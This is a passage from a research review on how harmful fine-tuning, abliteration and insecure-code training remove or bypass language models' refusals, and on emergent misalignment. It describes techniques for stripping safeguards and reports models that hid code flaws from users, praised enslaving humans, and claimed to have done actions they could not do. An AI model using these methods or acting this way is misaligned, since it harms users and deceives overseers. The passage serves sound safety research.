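Kabir and Tiganj compared the altered models' activations on harmful prompts with the aligned model's at each layer. They used CKA and a related method, representational similarity analysis, which measures the distance between every pair of prompts in each model and checks whether the two sets of distances agree.

On both measures and in both model families, reinforcement learning kept the activations closest to the aligned model's, and imitation moved them furthest away. The model trained by reinforcement learning was also more similar to the abliterated model than the one trained by imitation was.

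Some of this drift is unrelated to harm. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe to distinguish long requests from short ones and applied it to models that had trained only on harmless data. At the last token before the answer, the probe kept a median of 58% of its original separation in the models whose refusals had weakened, and 72% in the others. Fine-tuning changes activations at that position whatever the data contains, so a low CKA score after imitation could reflect a change in how the model handles harm, a new style of answering, or damage to the model.

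Kabir and Tiganj also used reinforcement learning to train separate models on single categories of harm, such as deception or privacy violations. Each model became harmful across all 16 categories tested, and only modestly more so in the one it was trained on. The models' activations also formed a tight cluster. Kabir and Tiganj interpret this as convergence on a shared unsafe geometry, but the cluster alone is weak evidence of convergence, because models that have all stayed close to the same starting point must also be close to one another. Better evidence is that harmful behaviour spread to categories outside the training data, which suggests that the training changed a general tendency to comply.

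### Restoring the refusal direction

The repair test asks whether a model refuses again once it gets back the activity along the refusal direction that it had before. Let v be that direction, scaled to length one, and let h be the altered model's activation at some layer and token. Its projection is α = h·v. The aligned model, reading the same prompt, has the projection α_aligned. The patch is

h′ = h + λ(α_aligned − α)v.

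If the aligned model's projection is 3 and the altered model's is 0.5, then λ = 1 adds 2.5 along v and brings the projection back to 3, while λ = 2 adds 5 and overshoots to 5.5. The component perpendicular to v does not change. Kabir and Tiganj tried different layers and values of λ, and ran the same procedure with random directions to check that any recovery depended on v.

Before the patch, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of the aligned model's projection than the imitation models did, and abliteration had removed nearly all of it. After the patch, the abliterated models largely recovered their refusals, the models trained by reinforcement learning partly recovered theirs, and the imitation models did not recover. The order was the same in Qwen and Llama.

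The patch's success on the abliterated model was almost guaranteed, because the patch restores exactly what abliteration removed. This result is most useful as a check on the method. It shows that the later layers can still turn a signal along v into a refusal if nothing else has changed.

The models trained with reinforcement learning still had much of the refusal signal while they complied, so losing the signal can't fully explain their compliance. Training must also have changed how the rest of the network responds to the signal. Strengthening the signal overcomes some of that change, which is why the models partly recovered.

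The patch may have failed after imitation for several reasons. Later layers may have stopped using v, or the model may now represent refusal along some other direction. The patch might also start a refusal that the model doesn't finish. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a code model trained on harmful answers gave a refusing opening a probability of at least 0.9 on 32 requests, but on 22 of them it began to refuse and then produced harmful content. A patch that acts mainly on the decision to start refusing could fail in the same way. A model as damaged as the Llama version may also be unable to write a coherent refusal under any patch.

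The patch is of little practical use as a repair because it needs the aligned model's projection on every prompt, and anyone with the aligned model could use that model instead. Kabir and Tiganj therefore treat the patch as a diagnostic. It acts along only one direction, v, but Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions can control refusal, so a failed patch doesn't rule out a repair that uses more of them.

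### An awkward result for a two-way division

Reinforcement learning toward harm leaves a model closer to the aligned model, and to the abliterated one, than imitation does. The imitation model differs most from the others in general ability, activations and response to repair. Most of these measurements therefore do not fit a simple division into "alignment removed", which would cover abliteration, and "harm learned", which would cover both kinds of harmful fine-tuning.

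This fits the hypothesis that the training method matters more than the aim. Shenfeld and colleagues explained, for harmless tasks, that reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, and the same explanation could apply here. An aligned model occasionally complies with a harmful request, and reinforcement learning can make those rare answers common without teaching the model a new way to write.

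An earlier comparison of the two kinds of harmful training is consistent with this. On harmful requests, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.18 after harmful imitation and 0.03 after harmful reinforcement learning. On ordinary requests, the figures were 0.13 and 0.02.

One of Kabir and Tiganj's tests does divide the models by aim, however. They asked about things that do not exist and counted how often each model played along, as if the invented thing were real. These are the percentages of such requests that each model accepted:

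| Model | Aligned | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 60.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama | 16.0 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 12.5 |

The contrast is especially clear in Llama, where abliteration left the model about as sceptical as before, while both kinds of harmful training made it accept almost anything. The model trained by reinforcement learning also claimed to have completed actions for which it had no tools. It is far from the aligned model on this measure, although its mathematical ability is intact and its activations are similar.

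The likely reason is that harmful training rewards or demonstrates answering and never rewards saying that a request can't be met. A model can satisfy that objective by learning to go along with every request, harmful or not. Training added this tendency, whereas removing the refusal direction did not produce it in Llama. The imitation models' answers were often confused, though, so general damage may also have contributed in their case.

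Kabir and Tiganj then gave the models trained by reinforcement learning a little more training that rewarded them for admitting when they couldn't do something. Llama's acceptance rate fell from 97.0% to 2.0%, and Qwen's from 98.8% to 78.8%. Both models remained about as willing to answer harmful requests as before. So the same training can produce both behaviours, and later training can still separate them, at least in Llama. It would be useful to know whether rewarding a model only for complying with harmless requests also makes it accept everything. If it does, the habit has more to do with rewarding compliance than with harm.

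### Harmful content or general damage

The comparison of the three routes does not show how much of imitation's effect on these models came from the harmful content. Kabir and Tiganj did not include a run that imitated harmless answers with equal strength, or match the models by how far their weights had moved. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was 100 times higher for imitation than for reinforcement learning, and the number of updates also differed. They acknowledge that the greater losses after imitation may partly reflect these choices.

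With a harmless run, a researcher could measure how much imitation alone lowers a model's score and subtract that amount. Suppose imitating harmful answers lowers the model's coding score by 14 points, and imitating harmless answers with the same settings lowers it by 12. Only two points of the drop would then be attributable to the harmful content. If the harmless run didn't lower the score at all, all 14 points would be.

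Training a model to imitate harmless examples can do a lot of damage, but large losses occur only in some runs, and a high learning rate is one of the main causes. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless tasks at many settings. In two runs that taught Qwen to use software tools, the tool-use scores differed by only 1.03 points, but the run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. In another test, Llama learned to answer general-knowledge questions as well by imitation as by reinforcement learning, with essentially no loss elsewhere.

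The losses also look similar across the two studies. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, most of the losses were on tests where the model had to write something, including coding, mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores fell less. Kabir and Tiganj's imitation models lost heavily on the same written tests, but also on some multiple-choice ones, such as truthfulness and social bias. The harmful content or a harsher training run could explain those additional losses.

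Training a model to imitate harmful answers can leave its general abilities almost intact. Liu and colleagues used imitation to bring Qwen2.5-7B close to the maximum harmfulness score, and its average accuracy on two classification tasks and school mathematics went from 87.9% to 87.7%. Llama-3.1-8B lost more, falling from 81.0% to 67.4% after imitation, compared with 75.3% after reinforcement learning. These tests are easier than some of Kabir and Tiganj's, so smaller losses are to be expected, but the Qwen result still shows that a model can learn to imitate harm without severe damage.

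Even the rise in harmful compliance doesn't require harmful training data. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions, its harmful compliance rose from 0.7% to between 53.5% and 84.4%, depending on the dataset and the run. This experiment is the closest to the missing control because it trained the same model by imitation on harmless data, but its settings differed from Kabir and Tiganj's, and it did not measure general ability, reflection or repair. The amount of training may also matter for emergent misalignment, which early stopping removed in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

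Matching the models by distance from their starting weights probably wouldn't remove the confound. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of how far the weights had moved and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. Matching by KL divergence might work better, though *Retaining by Doing* found only a loose link between KL divergence and forgetting.

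A better design would train models on every combination of harmful or harmless answers with imitation or reinforcement learning, at several strengths each. The researcher could then compare models that had lost the same amount of general ability. If a harmful and a harmless imitation run both lowered mathematics scores by ten points, but only the harmful one made the model stop responding to the reflection prompt, that would be good evidence that the harmful content itself had an effect.

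The same caution applies to the claim that reinforcement learning is gentler. Joshi and colleagues argue that careful settings remove much of its apparent advantage, but they did not find that it always disappears. They compared imitation with a method in which the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the correct one. They chose settings that balanced learning against forgetting. When they trained Qwen on bar-exam questions, it gained 23.3 points with imitation and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while with training on its own answers it gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. On scientific questions, imitation caused slightly less forgetting. The method may therefore matter in some cases, but we can't tell how much from a single imitation run at a high learning rate.

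### What two small models can show

Kabir and Tiganj used two models, both small by current standards, and do not report repeating the training with different random seeds. When Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and harmless dataset three times, harmful compliance differed between the repeats by a median of five points and by as much as 26. A difference of a few points between two of Kabir and Tiganj's models could therefore come from chance alone.

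The larger differences are more reliable. The three routes ranked in the same order on activation similarity and repair in both families, and a gap as wide as that between 1.53 and 4.29 on the reflection test is unlikely to be noise. The size of each effect is much less certain. Imitation lowered Qwen's coding score from 85.4 to 71.3 and Llama's from 68.3 to zero, so an average of the two would not be accurate for either model.

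Results from two models are enough to refute the general claim that harmful compliance always comes with the same internal state. If it did, versions of Qwen made to comply in different ways could not have responded so differently to the same prompt and the same patch. This counts against the strict version of the removable-layer hypothesis. The results don't show whether a frontier model would have the same differences, or what caused the imitation model's condition. On present evidence, the safest description of the imitation model is that it learned to comply and also suffered general damage. We can't yet say how much of that damage came from the harmful content of its training.

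## Fine-tuning on harmful answers compared with fine-tuning on a new identity

Kabir and Tiganj compared training methods that had the same aim, whereas an earlier experiment by Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), *No Two Devils Alike*, used one method and varied what the model imitated. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful answers and another on an equally small set of examples that changed the assistant's stated identity but contained no harmful answers.

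GPT-4 rated the models' responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The aligned model averaged close to 1, while both fine-tuned models averaged about 4.5, and roughly three quarters of their answers scored 5. For the later tests, Leong and colleagues chose saved versions of the two fine-tuned models whose scores were most similar, so that they would be comparing models that behaved alike.

Fine-tuning on the new identity was therefore enough to produce harmful answers, as was fine-tuning on ordinary instructions in Cao and colleagues' experiments. But the identity training was designed to remove refusals, so it is a less neutral control than the ordinary instructions.

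Leong and colleagues divided refusal into three stages to find out whether the two models complied for the same reason. First, a model detects that a request is harmful and turns this into a signal to refuse. Second, it opens its reply with a word such as "Sorry". Third, it completes the refusal without adding harmful content. A failure at any stage can produce the same harmful answer.

### Recognising harm

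Activation patching showed that in the aligned model, information about harm passed from the harmful words to the template tokens at about layer 10 of 32. These tokens follow the request and mark the switch to the assistant's turn. The information reached the last template token at about layer 14, and later layers turned it into a signal to refuse.

Leong and colleagues then built a probe for each layer from the difference between the aligned model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at that last token. They applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. In the aligned model, the probes separated the two kinds of request well from about layer 14 to the last layer. In the model trained on harmful answers, they worked until about layer 19 and then became much less accurate. In the model trained on a new identity, they performed almost as they had in the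 aligned model.

Training on harmful answers moved the activations for harmful requests much further than those for harmless ones, while identity training moved both by about the same distance. Leong and colleagues conclude that the shift from identity training is perpendicular to the harm direction.

The stronger evidence for a perpendicular shift is that the probes kept their accuracy at a fixed threshold, since a shift along the harm direction can also produce equal distances. Suppose the first coordinate represents harm, a harmful request sits at (4, 0), a harmless one at (1, 0), and the probe's threshold is 2.5. Adding (0, 2) to both is a perpendicular shift, and the probe still classifies them correctly. Adding (−2, 0) moves both just as far along the harm direction, to (2, 0) and (−1, 0). The gap between them is still 3, but the harmful request is now below the threshold, so the probe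 misclassifies it.

### Starting a refusal

A model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Leong and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed the scores of common opening words after harmful requests:

| Change in score | Trained on harmful answers | Trained on a new identity |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| "Here" | +3.7 | +4.5 |
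| Average of words that fell | −7.0 | −3.9 |
| Average of words that rose | +4.1 | +3.9 |

Adding x to the gap between two words' scores multiplies the odds of one word over the other by eˣ. The gap between "Here" and "Sorry" grew by 14.0 after training on harmful answers, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2 million. It grew by 9.6 after identity training, which multiplies them by about 15,000. Either change is large enough to turn a confident refusal into an answer, but training on harmful answers lowered the scores of the refusing words almost twice as much as identity training did.

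The logit lens, which reads a component's output as if it were the model's final output, shows where these changes came from. In both models, the last layer's MLP, the block that processes each token separately, contributed most. Together with the attention heads above layer 23, it raised the scores of compliant openings enough to outweigh the refusal signal from earlier layers.

Training on harmful answers also made the MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 lower the scores of refusal words, while identity training had little of this effect. The probes began to fail in the same layers, so Leong and colleagues infer that these MLPs block the refusal signal. The overlap makes this plausible, but they did not test it by restoring the MLPs' original outputs.

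The identity-trained model therefore seems to have kept a refusal signal that a stronger signal overrode. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern after briefly fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary instructions. The scores of refusing words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and went higher. When they swapped activations between the aligned and fine-tuned versions, the final layer had the most influence on which kind of word scored higher.

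### Completing a refusal

Leong and colleagues tested the last stage by giving each fine-tuned model the beginning of a refusal written by the aligned model and having the fine-tuned model continue the text. They then divided the number of unsafe responses by the number the same model gave without this opening. For example, a model that gave 80 unsafe answers on its own and 40 after the opening would have a ratio of 0.5.

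Even when the opening was 50 tokens long, the ratio stayed at around 0.5. A model given most of a polite refusal as its opening could still go on to help. A system prompt with an instruction to behave safely reduced the problem only slightly.

The identity-trained model generally did worse on this test than the model trained on harmful answers, even though its harm signal was closer to the aligned model's. So a model can keep more of one part of refusal and less of another, and neither of these two is closer to the aligned model in every respect.

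Guo and colleagues also found that starting the model's answer with the opening of a refusal could halve the rate of harmful answers. They treat this as a sign that the model's internal safety information is intact, since the opening teaches the model nothing new. Leong and colleagues interpret a similar figure as damage to the model's ability to complete a refusal. Both interpretations can be right, because a model may keep the information but use it unreliably.

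### Whether the probe measured harm or refusal

Leong and colleagues placed their probes at the last token before the answer, but later work suggests that the model's activity there reflects refusal more than harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this position with the last token of the request, using cases where an aligned model had mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

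When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they were closer to those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The earlier activations therefore seem to reflect the content of the request, while the later ones seem to reflect what the model is about to do.

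Zhao and colleagues defined a harm direction from activations at the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a rise in refusals can't show which one represents harm.

To distinguish the harm direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model normally answers "No" for a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

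The result for the harm direction is good causal evidence, because a direction that only produced refusing words would have made "No" more likely. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that adding this direction to a harmful request changes "Certainly" to "No", but "No" is itself a refusing word, so the change is hard to interpret as a judgement about harm. A reader raised a similar concern under the LessWrong post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by producing refusing words directly.

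Cao and colleagues' results are further evidence that the end of the request and the end of the template carry different information. They used harmless prompts written to look harmful, which aligned models often refuse. Their probes flagged between 47% and 83% of these prompts as harmful at the end of the template, depending on the aligned model, and between 1% and 6% at the end of the request.

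The signal that weakened after layer 19 in the 2024 probe results may therefore have been mostly the model's inclination to refuse. Leong and colleagues' result still holds for their first stage, which they defined to include turning recognition of harm into a refusal signal, but it doesn't show that the model had stopped recognising harm. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harm signal.

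### Adding a harm signal to a harmless prompt

If recognition and refusal are separate, a researcher should be able to increase one without the other. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this with 100 prompts that had an innocent meaning and a possible sinister one. They added a harm direction to three aligned models and counted how often each model gave a prompt a harmful interpretation. The last two columns are percentages of those cases.

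| Model | Harmful interpretation | Refused | Dark content with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |

Without the added direction, Mistral gave harmful interpretations of 27% of the prompts and Qwen of 8%, and neither refused any of them.

Llama's results fit the paper's title, since it usually took the prompt in a harmful sense and answered anyway. Mistral and Qwen nearly always refused when they took the prompt in a harmful sense. Their results are compatible with separate signals for recognising harm and refusing, because one can trigger the other, but they don't support the idea that aligned models in general can recognise harm without refusing.

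The type of prompt may also explain some of Llama's behaviour. Half the prompts asked for a story or description. In Wu and colleagues' examples, Llama made the stories and descriptions darker but refused when the prompt asked for instructions, and writing a grim story is not necessarily a failure to refuse.

Wu and colleagues also added a refusal direction to harmless instructions, none of which the models had refused before. Llama then refused 96% of one set and 64% of another. Mistral refused 42% and 6%, and Qwen 18% and 28%. The direction's effect therefore varies a lot between models.

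Similar separations appear in other kinds of model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer (absolute cosine similarity at most 0.10). *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions diverge most in the late layers. Researchers have also found a comparable separation in models' weights.

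### Harmful fine-tuning in newer models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct update to the 2024 result in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They trained six newer aligned models on harmful answers, then applied frozen probes from the original versions. After the heaviest training, the probes still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the model, layer and run. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts did so about 84% of the time, and the probes beat it in 67 of 72 measurements.

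The probes did much worse with their original thresholds, classifying at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72. Training had shifted the scores for all prompts, so a threshold set on the aligned model was often in the wrong place, even when the prompts kept their order. A frozen probe's accuracy can therefore drop because its threshold no longer fits, even if little information about harm has been lost.

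Lee and colleagues also tested pretrained versions of their models. Probes ranked the prompts correctly 90.7% to 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% to 97.6% in the aligned versions. The ability to distinguish harmful requests seems to come mostly from pretraining, which would explain why it survives so much further training.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 18 pairs of models before and after assistant training. The training did not consistently make harm easier to detect, but in every pair it made MLPs promote refusing words more strongly in response to harmful prompts. The median share of this promotion that came from the final quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. This fits Leong and colleagues' finding that the last MLP did most to change the opening words, since fine-tuning had its largest effect close to where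 alignment seems to produce the refusal.

Results from newer models therefore support the claim that a model can stop refusing harmful requests and still recognise harm. They give less support to the claim that training on harmful answers destroys this recognition while other training preserves it, although Kabir and Tiganj's imitation models gave weaker judgements of harm when asked.

None of these newer studies repeated the identity training. The closest substitute, harmless fine-tuning, gives a different result. In the models whose refusals it weakened, Cao and colleagues' probes, at their original thresholds, missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the end of the template, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Leong and colleagues saw no comparable loss after identity training. Identity training may remove refusals in an unusual way, or Llama 2 may differ from later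 models. Repeating the identity training on a newer model, with probes at both positions, would help decide between these explanations.

If a model can still recognise harm after fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that the fine-tuning only undid its alignment rather than training it toward harm. Models can keep this ability after training on harmful answers, a new identity or ordinary instructions, probably because they learned to recognise harm before alignment began.

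## Insecure code: a return to the pretrained model or a new kind of behaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code still refused most harmful requests but sometimes gave malicious answers to innocent questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. It differs from the failures described so far, in which the main sign of lost alignment was that a model answered harmful requests.

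A model that had only lost its alignment should refuse less, so emergent misalignment looks like something the training added. Some researchers argue instead that the malice was already in the pretrained model.

### The experiment and its controls

In the talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Evans explained that each training example paired a novice's simple request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes responded to neutral prompts, such as a request for three thoughts about humans and AI, by writing that AI should enslave humans, expressing admiration for Nazis or giving dangerous advice without a warning.

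A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of the model's usual behaviour, because Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions partly for their interesting answers.

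Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models. One learned from secure code and showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Another, the educational control, learned from the same insecure answers, but the users in its data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. It showed almost no misalignment. The effect therefore depends on the context of the code. In the original data, the assistant acted maliciously by hiding the flaws from novices.

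The most relevant comparison is with a "jailbroken" model, which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, as in the harmful fine-tuning of earlier sections. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight neutral questions. Evans reported that the insecure-code model mostly refused harmful requests and that its overall pattern of responses was very different from the jailbroken model's.

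Each of these models was worse than the other on one of the two tests. If harmful compliance and emergent misalignment were two degrees of the same change, one model should have been worse on both. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can become malicious without becoming compliant, and the reverse. "Training toward harm" also covers at least two things, since one model learned to comply with harmful requests and the other learned to harm users who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

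The comparison shows only that training a model for compliance need not make it hostile. Such training can still change other behaviour, as when Kabir and Tiganj's models started answering requests about things that don't exist as if they did.

### How often the effect appears

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. It counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in each of two runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that training on insecure code lowered alignment in four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

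In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the educational control did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf found that 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version. The contrast that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o may therefore appear only in more capable models. This matters for research on model internals, which requires open models and has mostly used ones with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

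### The same training on a pretrained model

A pretrained model has little alignment to lose. If insecure code only removes alignment, it should do little to such a model.

Evans reported that pretrained models also became emergently misaligned, and more so than aligned models tested in the same way. The researchers had to put the questions into a template resembling the coding prompts, because the pretrained models otherwise answered with code. The template also made the aligned models more misaligned, so the two kinds of model can be compared only when both are tested with it.

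A pretrained model may give some misaligned answers before any fine-tuning, so the secure-code control is still necessary. The gap between training on insecure and secure code appeared even earlier in the pretrained models than in the aligned ones, though Evans said he didn't know how robust this was.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives weaker support. It tested completions of neutral sentences, a task that suits pretrained and aligned models equally, and scored them from 0 to 10. These are the numbers of points by which the insecure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored below the secure version:

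| Starting model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Aligned | 3.06 | 4.42 |

A pretrained version of Qwen3-30B also showed a significant drop in one of two runs. These drops are hard to explain as lost alignment. Some pretrained models pick up assistant-like behaviour from their data, so these models may have had a little alignment to lose, but probably not enough to explain a drop half as large as the aligned model's.

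The aligned DeepSeek fell further, which is what we would expect if insecure code both removed alignment and added something else. Across models, those that started out better aligned also fell further (a correlation of −0.60), which the paper takes as a sign that insecure code erodes alignment. However, a model that starts with a high score has more room to fall, and the paper warns that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

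### The case for erosion

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that insecure code erodes alignment and lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* had suggested something similar about GPT-4o. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, a judge rated the new model's answers as much more likely to come from a human. The post interprets this as a sign that the model had lost its later training and become more like an old-fashioned text predictor.

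The post also lists results that don't fit. The model trained on secure code also lost coherence but did not become misaligned. Betley and colleagues had produced misalignment by training on number sequences from a model they had told to be evil, and the post has no explanation for that.

In a comment, one of the original researchers asked for a better test, checking whether the insecure-code model resembles a pretrained model more than the secure and educational controls do. Giordani didn't run this test either. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after training on insecure code, which I'll call the misaligned model.

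#### Output probabilities

Giordani first took a malicious answer from the original paper, in which a model wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The aligned model gave this text a low probability, while the pretrained and misaligned models both gave it a higher one. After the words "I wish I could", the aligned model strongly favoured words such as "help". The other two models spread probability more widely, across words including "control" and "erase".

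This looks like a return to the pretrained model, but Giordani reports the same pattern for harmless text in an appendix. The table gives the average log-probability of a whole answer, which is closer to zero for more likely answers, and the entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain about the next token.

| Text | Measure | Pretrained | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers to factual questions | Log-probability | −43.1 | −77.5 | −33.9 |
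| | Entropy | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| Ordinary instructions | Log-probability | −95.3 | −123.9 | −81.9 |
| | Entropy | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Harmful answers | Log-probability | −171.2 | −235.3 | −164.7 |
| | Entropy | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

The misaligned model raised the probability of true answers as well as harmful ones, so the increase can't be specific to malice. A simpler explanation is that an aligned model puts most of its probability on text in its own style and little on text that someone else wrote. Fine-tuning on another source's answers would weaken that preference, whatever the answers contained.

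The two measures also differ on how far the model returned toward its pretrained state. For true answers, the log-probability moved 127% of the way from the aligned model's value to the pretrained model's, but the entropy moved only 25%. In all nine datasets Giordani tested, the misaligned model's entropy was closer to the aligned model's than to the pretrained model's.

#### Gradients

Giordani then compared the insecure examples with the educational ones, which have the same answers. For 400 examples of each kind, he calculated the gradient for one set of weights in the aligned model's last layer. Gradients tended to be similar within each dataset but perpendicular or opposed between the two. He interprets this as a sign that the datasets push the model in conflicting directions.

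However, he subtracted the gradients' average before comparing them, and that step alone can make similar gradients look opposed. Suppose an insecure example has the gradient (10, 1) and an educational one has (10, −1). They point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. Subtracting the average is a reasonable way to find a difference between two datasets, but it can't show that they push a model in opposite directions overall.

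Nadaf's measurements suggest that they mostly push the same way, at least in the 14-billion-parameter model. For each neutral question, he calculated the margin

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer),

and measured how the first step of fine-tuning would change it. Both datasets raised the margin. The insecure code raised it more in 69% of the 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the rise that the two datasets shared. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary harmless chat raised it more than insecure code did.

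Most of this early movement toward misaligned answers therefore does not come from malicious data. The small additional effect of insecure code may also explain a disagreement about timing. Evans saw a difference in log-probabilities between insecure and secure training very early in training, whereas *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a significant difference in the models' answers only later. A small change in probability could build up for some time before it changes what a model writes.

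Giordani acknowledges that structural differences between the datasets could explain his result. His gradients also can't show a return to the pretrained model, because he didn't compare them with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones. Bach and colleagues made that comparison for harmless data and found only weak similarity.

#### Projection by layer

Giordani considers the activations his strongest evidence. At each layer l, he averaged the activations over the first 64 tokens of many insecure-code answers and defined an alignment direction,

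v_l = μ_l(aligned) − μ_l(pretrained).

He then projected all three models' activations onto this direction. In the early layers, the misaligned model stayed close to the aligned one. From about layer 30, it drifted toward the pretrained model.

A two-number example shows why this isn't enough to establish a return. Put the pretrained model at (0, 0), the aligned model at (4, 0) and the misaligned model at (1, 5). The alignment direction is horizontal, so the projections are 0, 4 and 1. The misaligned model seems to have gone

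(4 − 1) / (4 − 0) = 75%

of the way back. But its distance from the pretrained model is √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1, and the aligned model's is only 4. By distance, training on insecure code has left the model farther from its pretrained state than it was before.

The change from the aligned model to the misaligned one is (−3, 5), which has energy 9 + 25 = 34. Only 9/34 of that, or 26%, lies along the alignment direction. A projection onto this direction can't detect the rest, which might be the source of the malice. Giordani's activations have 327,680 numbers (5,120 for each of 64 tokens), and the projection keeps one coordinate. Giordani could easily report the full distances and the share of the movement along v_l as well.

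The drift also appeared on harmless text. Giordani takes this as a sign that alignment has eroded everywhere, but the model could equally have lost the assistant's usual style. Measuring the drift in the educational model would help to settle this. If its activations drift just as far but it doesn't become malicious, the drift can't be the cause of the malice.

#### Directions shared with toxic text

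Giordani also asked why training on insecure code affects a model's other behaviour. He took the difference between the aligned and pretrained models' activations, once on insecure code and once on toxic conversations, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of each difference. The second direction for insecure code closely matched the first for toxic conversations. He concludes that the aligned model suppresses insecure code and toxic text through a shared mechanism, so training that weakens it for code also weakens it everywhere else.

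This is a sensible explanation of how damage could spread, but the calculation doesn't include the misaligned model. The result shows that alignment changed the model's response to both kinds of text in a similar way, but not whether insecure code reversed that change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites the result as showing that misaligned activations converge with the pretrained model's, but Giordani didn't compare those two sets of activations.

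He also repeated the calculation with refusals in place of the toxic answers. The direction that had matched best now had the most negative similarity, which he treats as further support. But singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of a direction, since (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) describe the same line. Unless something else fixes the sign, a similarity of −0.9 means the same as one of 0.9.

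Giordani's evidence makes it likely that training on insecure code undoes some of alignment's effects on the model's style and activations, but it gives little reason to think that this causes the model's malicious behaviour.

### A shared direction for misalignment

Other researchers have looked for misalignment inside the model without assuming that it comes from the pretrained model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, then subtracted the model's average activation over aligned answers from its average over misaligned ones. When they added the resulting direction to the original aligned model's activations, up to half of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction from a fine-tuned model's activations lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 11.25% to zero.

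Removing the same direction from a model fine-tuned on different data, reckless advice about extreme sports, also lowered the rate, from 20.2% to 4.5%. This suggests that different kinds of bad advice lead to much the same internal change.

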